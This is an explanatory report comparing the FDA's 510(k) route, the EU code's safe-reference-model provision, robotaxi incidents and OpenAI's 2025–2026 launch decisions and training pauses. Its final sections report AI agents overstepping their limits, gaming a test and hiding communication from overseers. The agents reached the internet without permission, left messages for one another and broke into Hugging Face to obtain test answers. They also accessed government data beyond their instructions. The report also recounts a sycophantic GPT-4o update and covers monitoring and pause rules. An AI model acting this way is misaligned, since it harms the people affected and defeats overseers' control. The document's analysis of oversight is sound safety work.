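The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) route was, with some exceptions, not designed to evaluate safety and effectiveness. It also thought the route couldn't be turned into such an evaluation as long as the test was equivalence to any previously cleared device. It advised the FDA to gather the information needed to design a replacement rather than spend more money on improving the route. The replacement would check devices before and after they went on sale.

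The committee did not think there was a public-health crisis. Doctors had kept using most of the older medium-risk devices for decades, which gave the committee some confidence in them. But it also found the information on how devices performed after sale too poor to be useful for judging safety. This weakens the case from long use, which is good evidence of safety only if somebody would have noticed the failures.

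Congress kept the route. In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the FDA argues that most devices cleared this way use technology with a long, untroubled history, and that requiring full approval for all of them would delay treatments and divert its staff from riskier products. It says fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices are recalled each year and the average application has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. The agency has disqualified 1,758 devices as predicates since 1976, 84% of them since 2012.

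The disqualifications are the best part of this defence, because they let the FDA use what it learns about a type of device to stop new devices from relying on that type. The page count shows only that companies submit more material. The recall rate is reassuring about faults that doctors and patients can see, such as a broken pump, but less so about faults that stay hidden for years.

### AI medical devices

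Most AI medical devices in the United States were authorised through the 510(k) route. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, of which 1,553, or 96.2%, were 510(k) clearances. Another 21 devices went through premarket approval, and the other 40 used De Novo, a route for low- and medium-risk devices that have no predicate. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology tasks such as helping doctors read scans.

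AI devices are already being cleared for their likeness to devices that were themselves cleared this way. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that the AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024 relied on 141 main predicates, 137 of which had come through the same route. Fifty of the predicates did not use AI. An AI device can have the same purpose as older software and still fail in different ways, for example by doing badly on patients unlike those in its training data.

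Companies also reuse predicates quickly, which leaves little time for faults to emerge. Among predicates that more than one device relied on in 2024, the median time from clearance to reuse was 1.4 years. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that half of the recalls came more than about 15 months after the device reached the market.

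*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Based on the paper's figures, the risk of a first recall was highest when devices had the shortest track record, at about 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year for the next two years and about 0.9% a year for the two after that.

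The benefit of clinical testing is less clear. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. In Ren and colleagues' sample of 903 devices, the recall rate was 7.8% for those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. But devices that combine software with hardware were also recalled far more often than software alone. After adjusting for such differences, they estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

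Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. If a program overlooks a tumour and the radiologist trusts it, the mistake may never be traced to the program. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence for one device can carry over to all the devices whose clearance relies on it.

For generative AI, which writes text or creates images, the FDA is considering an approach that would be more like examining a new doctor than comparing a new device with an old one. Its 2026 discussion paper proposes testing a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

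### The EU's safe reference models

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI include a similar shortcut. Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code's safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

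Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree to write a safety framework and to assess each model fully before selling it. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable with a safety margin. It must also protect the model's weights, send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, and report serious incidents. The first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

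Some of these duties fall away if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Appendix 2 of the Code sets three conditions for a reference model:

1. It went on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment, with acceptable results, and the AI Office has received its report.
2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For a competitor's model, the company would need very detailed information to benefit from the same assumption, including the weights.
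3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must also meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, though the company may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. There must be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably make the new one materially riskier. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify on cyberattack risk but not on manipulation risk.

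| Duty | For a model that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Falls away for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Falls away for that risk |
| Update the report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | Falls away if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified |
| Publish a summary of the report, where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Falls away |
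| Carry out the company's own assessment, report to the AI Office and report incidents | Remains |

The first condition for a reference model resembles the American treatment of devices sold before 1976. A model on sale before July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The exception for older reference models should matter less each year. DePuy could rely on hips from before 1976 through a long series of changes, but an AI company can't use a model from 2024 as the reference for one that scores much higher. Its newest models will need a recent reference that has gone through the full assessment.

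### Whether small differences can add up

Suppose a company releases ten successors to a safe reference model, and each is 3% riskier than the one before. A 3% increase might well count as immaterial. But the tenth model's risk, relative to the original, is

1.03^10 ≈ 1.34

or 34% higher. If the company had to compare every successor with the original, the tenth could be no more than 3% riskier.

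| Successor | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Up to 3% riskier than the original | Up to 3% |
| 5th | Up to 16% | Up to 3% |
| 10th | Up to 34% | Up to 3% |
| 20th | Up to 81% | Up to 3% |

Benchmarks can easily miss each step. Suppose the original model correctly answers half of 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and each successor's score is 3% higher than the last. The first successor scores 51.5%. With that many questions, two equally able models can differ by about four percentage points by chance, so the rise looks like noise. The tenth successor scores about 67%, and that 17-point gap is too large to be noise. A company would see the drift only by comparing a successor with the original.

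Whether the Code permits such a chain depends on whether a model that used the exemption can later become a reference itself. The Code doesn't expressly forbid this, but a model released after the chapter's publication can be a reference only if it has completed the full risk assessment. Under Appendix 2, if a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the model that relied on it. That wording implies that a model with an exemption has not completed the full assessment. If so, it can't be a reference, and the chain stops after one step.

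A company could argue that the duty to bring in outside evaluators contains its own exception for similarly safe models, so a company that uses the exception has done everything the assessment requires for that model. This argument is reasonable but weaker, because under the Code its terms should also be read in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

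Even if the Code allows chains of comparisons, drift would be harder than it was for hip implants. Every model still needs a finding that its own risks are acceptable, whereas the FDA had to find only that the ASR XL was as safe as its predicates. This safeguard is weakened because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code is also stricter when a reference model later proves unsuitable. A model that relied on it loses its exemptions within six months unless the company finds a replacement, while an American device can stay on sale after its predicate is recalled.

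### Smaller siblings and unfamiliar risks

The provision makes most sense for smaller versions of a large model. Suppose a company releases one large model and three smaller ones trained on its outputs. If each had to be assessed for four risks, outside evaluators would make 16 assessments, or only four if all the smaller models qualify. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, so this would save considerable time. Qualified evaluators also seem to be scarce, since the Code allows for companies that look for one and can't find one. Their time is probably better spent on the large model, because its risks are still unknown.

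Lightweight benchmarks mostly test what a model can do, so they can miss ways in which a smaller model is riskier. A less capable model may be easier to trick into giving dangerous answers, or more likely to work around a restriction. Two versions of a model can also behave differently because of a choice made late in training, as probably happened with Mythos 5. The Code requires companies to consider a model's behaviour and safeguards as well as its scores, but the condition covers only "known" differences. A company that has tested a model less will know of fewer differences, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have found the others.

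A sensible compromise would be to keep a short outside check of each smaller model, focused on how it differs from the reference model, such as in what it refuses or which tools it can use. This would take far less time than a full evaluation and would test the assumption behind the exemption.

It would also help if companies had to name the reference model publicly. A company that uses the provision must justify it in its report to the AI Office, but it doesn't have to publish a summary of that report, so the public may not find out. A template for company safety frameworks from METR (2025) includes a section on similarly safe or safer models, which suggests that METR expected some companies to want the option, but isn't evidence that any has used it. Ardaugh and colleagues could reconstruct the hip's ancestry because they got the records from the FDA's database and freedom-of-information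 office. Outsiders trying to do the same for an AI model might not know which reference model the company had used.

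## Rules that met unforeseen situations: robotaxis in American cities

American regulators had no earlier driverless cars to judge the first ones against, so they let developers build a track record on public roads in stages. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis, or taxis with no driver. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by the end of July 2025 and, by the company's count, had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But several rules that engineers wrote to make robotaxis safer or less of a nuisance have done the opposite in situations the engineers hadn't foreseen.

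### The miles a proof would take

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three,

miles without a death = 3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

If driverless cars covered about 275 million miles without a death, we could say with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

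Fleets are now much larger. NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, put Waymo's pace in October 2025 at about two million miles a week. The times in this table assume that pace:

| What the cars would have to show | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than humans', if they have no failures at all | 275 million miles (2.6 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 weeks) |
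| Their own rate to within 20%, if it is close to humans' | 8.8 billion miles (85 years) | 125 million miles (14 months) |
| A rate lower than humans', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles (about 110 years) | 161 million miles (19 months) |

The last row requires so many miles because a 20% improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. Over 275 million miles, we would expect three deaths with human drivers and 2.4 with cars that are 20% safer. Larger improvements can be detected over far fewer miles.

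Nobody can drive the 275 million miles needed to prove safety on a private track, and a company can't drive them on public roads without permission. Regulators therefore had to allow the cars on public roads before their safety was proven, or never allow them. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, pilot studies, and rules designed to change as evidence came in. People would also have died during a delay, since human drivers were involved in about 32,000 deaths a year. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that cars allowed on the road early might improve faster and save more lives overall, although a backlash after a bad crash could stop the industry.

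California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets companies test first with a human ready to take over, and then without one, before they can offer the public rides. Companies with testing permits must report their miles and how often the human took control. They drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Permission to carry passengers also comes in steps. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan because the DMV had let the company expand into more of the state and use a new vehicle.

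Staged deployment limits how many people a fault can affect before anyone knows how common the fault is. But each stage provides evidence only about the situations that come up in it.

### Cruise's pull-over rule

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too. Fortune (2024) reports that the car detected a person and stopped, but misclassified the crash as a side-impact collision. It then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, severely injuring her.

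After most collisions, a car should pull over. If it stays in its lane, it can block ambulances or be hit by another driver, and San Francisco officials had already complained about robotaxis stopping in the street. The rule suited minor collisions with nobody in the car's way, and it depended on software to recognise what kind of collision had happened. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look, but the robotaxi moved off without establishing where the person it had detected had gone.

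Cruise briefed regulators and city officials the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to thevergetoday's *Cruise pedestrian dragging video driverless report*. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed it, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly.

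Cruise and General Motors then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and, according to Cruise, found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in those briefings. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that both companies were the firm's clients and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

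The finding about the briefings also didn't clear Cruise over its written reports. Humanoid Liability's *Cruise Robotaxi Shutdown* says the company deliberately gave federal regulators a false report. Cruise admitted in a 2024 agreement with prosecutors that its first report to NHTSA had left out the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped its driverless service in every city and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Cruise also recalled its cars to change how they behaved after a collision, but General Motors gave up the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

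Cruise had left out the dragging, which was the most useful part of the crash to learn from. Another driver caused the first impact, and a human in the robotaxi's place might also have hit the woman. But the dragging was a new kind of failure, and other developers with a pull-over rule needed to know about it.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on the side, is extended. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations by early December, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. One car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to a letter from the Austin district quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

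Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software included features to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. This is useful when a city bus is waiting to pull out, but some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be in its way and drove on.

The features weren't new, but the trouble started only with a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo rolled it out widely in mid-September, and the first known violation came on 22 September. The 100 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by July were therefore poor evidence about this behaviour, since nearly all of them were driven on software without the fault.

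Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that the cars were passing school buses more often. The company updated every affected car by 17 November and in December formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't punish anyone. The recall had corrected a rule in the software, but this car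 passed the bus because a person gave it the wrong answer.

Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, one Waymo and five driven by people. Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, but it is reasonable to expect more of a fleet, because a mistake it repeats in several cities is easier to correct than the mistakes of thousands of separate drivers.

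In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Later changes may have worked where the first did not, but the lack of citations doesn't establish that, because most violations don't lead to a citation unless somebody sees them. The bus in the January case carried cameras that film passing traffic, so the school district, unlike most people who deal with a new technology, had evidence that didn't depend on the company.

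### The power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars waited in the road with their hazard lights on and added to the traffic jams.

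Waymo had introduced the confirmations early on "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller power cuts. They stopped working because a larger fleet sent too many requests at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each take one minute to answer a request. If 1,000 cars together normally send two requests a minute, almost no car has to wait. If all 1,000 meet a dark signal at about the same time, the last one waits 50 minutes. With 100 cars and the same staff, the longest wait would be five minutes.

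This is a common-cause failure, like the failure of the two reactor pumps that shared a power supply. Testing one car at a dark signal would not have revealed it.

Waymo paused its service and had its cars park. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned the company to have the cars removed after hearing that they were obstructing emergency vehicles. Waymo then changed its software to give the cars information about wider power cuts, so that they could cross intersections with dark signals more decisively.

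Two engineering professors, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets reach a certain size. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman told Reuters (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2025). Their proposal fits the failure well because California's permits expand by area and by vehicle, but this hazard grew with the number of cars, in a city where Waymo had operated for years. Gridlock involving Waymo's cars returned on 4 July 2026, and Lurie asked the state for rules on emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

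### From city streets to freeways

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years on city streets. Freeway driving has its own hazards, and the company had to halt these rides twice within a year.

In spring 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving after problems around construction zones. It decided on a recall on 8 June, started updating the cars on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to a recall report published by NHTSA. Waymo had issued a separate recall in May because its cars slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but might not stop.

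In the autumn, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV banned the company's cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo stopped using freeways in its other cities too, and by the end of the month it had issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other was for not staying stopped when police used hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

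A software fix also needs a track record. If cars wrongly enter one in every 1,000 construction closures they meet, it takes about 3,000 closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the new software is any better. Waymo returned to freeways nine days after it began installing the June update. Simulations can supply more closures than the road does in that time, but simulated closures tend to resemble the ones engineers already know about.

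In 2026 the DMV could withdraw Waymo's permission to drive on freeways and leave its city service running because it had granted permission in parts. In 2023 it had suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations. The cases also differed because the DMV had accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its cars, and a regulator that can't trust a company's statements has little basis for deciding which parts of its service can safely continue.

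### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a claim quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That is a reduction of about 92%. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. They compared Waymo's crashes, taken from the reports that NHTSA requires, with human crashes in the same cities and on similar types of road. Injury crashes were significantly less common overall for Waymo's cars, and those with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less common, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

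Those results are too large to attribute to luck, but the human benchmark is less certain than it appears. Kalra and Paddock give three reasons. One year's crashes provide only an estimate of how safely people drive. Perhaps 60% of all crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported, so researchers have to correct for them. The benchmark also changes over time, with the death rate on American roads falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

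The benchmark also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Alcohol was involved in about 41% of fatal crashes. If we leave those crashes out but keep the miles the same, the benchmark falls from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to about 0.64, and the distance robotaxis must drive without a death to show they match it rises from 275 million miles to about 470 million. A city deciding whether robotaxis should replace its current drivers should use the 1.09 rate, but the 0.64 rate is fairer for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver.

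Waymo also drove the study's miles before it introduced the software that passed school buses and before it offered freeway rides to the public. The miles therefore provide little evidence about either, just as the Nimrod's sea patrols provided little evidence about refuelling in mid-air. And 56.7 million miles is far too few to draw firm conclusions about deaths.

Crash rates leave out some harms, such as a robotaxi delaying an ambulance without hitting anything. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a CNN investigation that described robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

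Even for crashes, a good average is compatible with a bad failure in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles in all conditions. A robotaxi has 0.2 per million in ordinary traffic but 10 per million in some unusual situation that makes up 0.1% of its miles. Its average is

(0.999 × 0.2) + (0.001 × 10) ≈ 0.21 per million miles

The robotaxi is 79% safer than a human overall but ten times as dangerous in the unusual situation. This would be hard to see in the record, because out of 100 million miles the cars would drive only 100,000 in that situation and have about one injury crash there.

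The average can also change suddenly if the unusual situation becomes common. If a disaster causes the robotaxi to drive half of its miles in that situation, its rate rises to 5.1 per million, about five times the human rate. So anyone planning for earthquakes should give little weight to the average from ordinary days. But the average is still the right figure for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, and a single terrible crash doesn't refute it. Regulators need the average to decide whether to allow the cars, and separate evidence about unusual situations to decide where and when they can operate and how many to allow.

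### Using the same methods for AI models

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can release it in stages, much as Waymo did. It can start with a few thousand users, or hold back abilities such as internet access. Publishing a model's weights makes the whole model available to everyone at once, so the developer can't stage the release after that.

The power cut suggests that the stages should also limit how many copies of a model run at once. Some AI agents, for instance, ask a person's permission before doing anything risky. This may work well for one agent but badly when 10,000 hit the same problem in the same minute. People answering that many requests will either cause delays or start approving them without looking. Even a worker who isn't rushed can be wrong, as the one in Michigan was.

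Regulators can also apply mandatory incident reporting to other kinds of AI. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. Federal investigators could then examine the crash themselves. They found that the car had detected the child and braked hard, and they found no evidence of speeding, according to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026). Developers of frontier models are only beginning to face similar duties. Cruise's false report is a reason to give investigators the underlying data as well as the company's summary.

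A single robotaxi can do only limited harm, because it can hurt only people in or near it. Society can tolerate learning from the first few crashes, terrible as they are for the victims, and a regulator can take the whole fleet off the road the same day. An epidemic started with the help of an AI model could kill far more people before anyone has written the first report. Staged release is a reasonable way to find out how often a model gives bad tax advice, but developers need another source of evidence about failures that society can't tolerate even once.

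AI models also usually lack a human baseline. People drive about three trillion miles a year in the United States, on the same streets as the robotaxis, and the police record many of their crashes. There is no comparable record of how often human security testers break into the wrong company's computers, as Claude models did in 2026, and a chatbot's work has no obvious equivalent of a mile. For loss of control, there is no human rate to compare with. Baselines exist for some narrower jobs, such as reading X-rays, where researchers can give doctors and a model the same images.

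Finally, most road users aren't trying to make a robotaxi crash, whereas people do search for the rare request that gets past a model's safeguards, which they can then reuse and share. An attacker may only ever put the model in a situation that is very rare in ordinary use, so a good average record is even less reassuring for a model than for a robotaxi.

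## Withdrawing a release and pausing training: OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

A company with no track record for a new model can still look to its earlier decisions, though people may disagree about what those decisions meant. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, and released the model in stages over nine months. In March 2025 OpenAI discussed that launch in a post about its approach to safety, and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history". According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post made OpenAI more inclined to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

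Seven weeks later OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update when the only evidence against it was a few testers' unease.

### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

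OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company knew before it launched the update. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the update. Some expert testers, who chat with each model before release, said this one felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone, and none specifically reported flattery. No test in the launch process measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company trusted the users' reaction and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

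The users' reaction was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI also looks at these ratings in its A/B tests. If people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, the training and the test favoured the same fault, and testing with more users would not have exposed it.

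The testers' unease deserved more weight. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Unease is then four times as likely with a faulty update as with a sound one, so it raises the odds of a fault from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of 31%. A good A/B test result doesn't lower that figure if a flattering model is as likely to pass as a sound one, and should raise it slightly if users prefer flattery. At 31%, OpenAI should have delayed if a faulty launch would do more than 9/4, or 2.25, times as much harm as a needless delay.

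The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem together. DePuy's hip implant similarly combined features that had each appeared in an earlier device.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a release even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. It also began adding tests for flattery, planned early trials with volunteers for some updates, and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. Changes like these turn a firm's decision into a precedent, because the next manager who wants to launch despite testers' doubts has to explain why the case differs from GPT-4o.

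Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published guide to how its models should behave had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the fault but had not made a test for it part of the launch process. The developer Simon Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the later, longer one to a good engineering report on an outage.

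The withdrawal was fairly easy because OpenAI could switch everyone back to an earlier version that people had already used, so OpenAI didn't need to set a condition for starting again.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. The 2025 rules applied to launches, so they did not cover this model.

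OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, the company took that service offline and made repairs. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

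In both the GPT-4o launch and the decision of 27 June, OpenAI carried on after people noticed something odd that no formal threshold covered. Information also failed to reach the leaders who handled the July outage, who did not realise that agents were exchanging messages or why this mattered.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and said it was separately reviewing its procedures. Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed that the technical report contained so little reflection on OpenAI's decision-making and safety culture.

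### The first pause

OpenAI stopped the test that had led to the attack, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also halted other research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could resume.

OpenAI disclosed a broader step on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good responses, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company "would pause" some training, but OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, so the public apparently heard about it only after it had ended.

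By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI had written this rule in advance, and doubt was enough to trigger it, just as doubt had been enough for Anthropic to first use its level 3 safeguards. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

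OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks ended. It said it would first use smaller training runs and tests to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing this. It disclosed the restart on 1 September in its post *Path to Astra* (2026), explaining that new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI also published encouraging results on Astra's alignment in that post, but it did not connect them with the decision to restart, even though evidence of alignment had been one of its conditions.

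It is also hard to tell who made that decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it was regularly briefing this committee on its new controls and their impact. But in its posts about the pause it wrote only that "we" had slowed down and then restarted, so readers can't tell whether the advisory group recommended the restart or whether anyone objected.

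OpenAI brought in outsiders to examine the attack. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings. Two METR staff and a contractor for Redwood Research studied how the agents had behaved, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) two days before the large run restarted. Investigating the last failure is useful, but it doesn't show that the fixes will work. OpenAI did not mention any outside check of the training environment before the restart.

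OpenAI also introduced a new rule that summer for handling doubtful alarms. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it now alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the staff on call had let a run continue without such proof.

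The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The rule may also be hard to follow if one fault sets off alarms in hundreds of runs at once, much as the dark traffic lights overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers.

### The September pause

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several summer incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one, agents found keys that gave access to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. A few hours later the company announced that it had paused training of its latest models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

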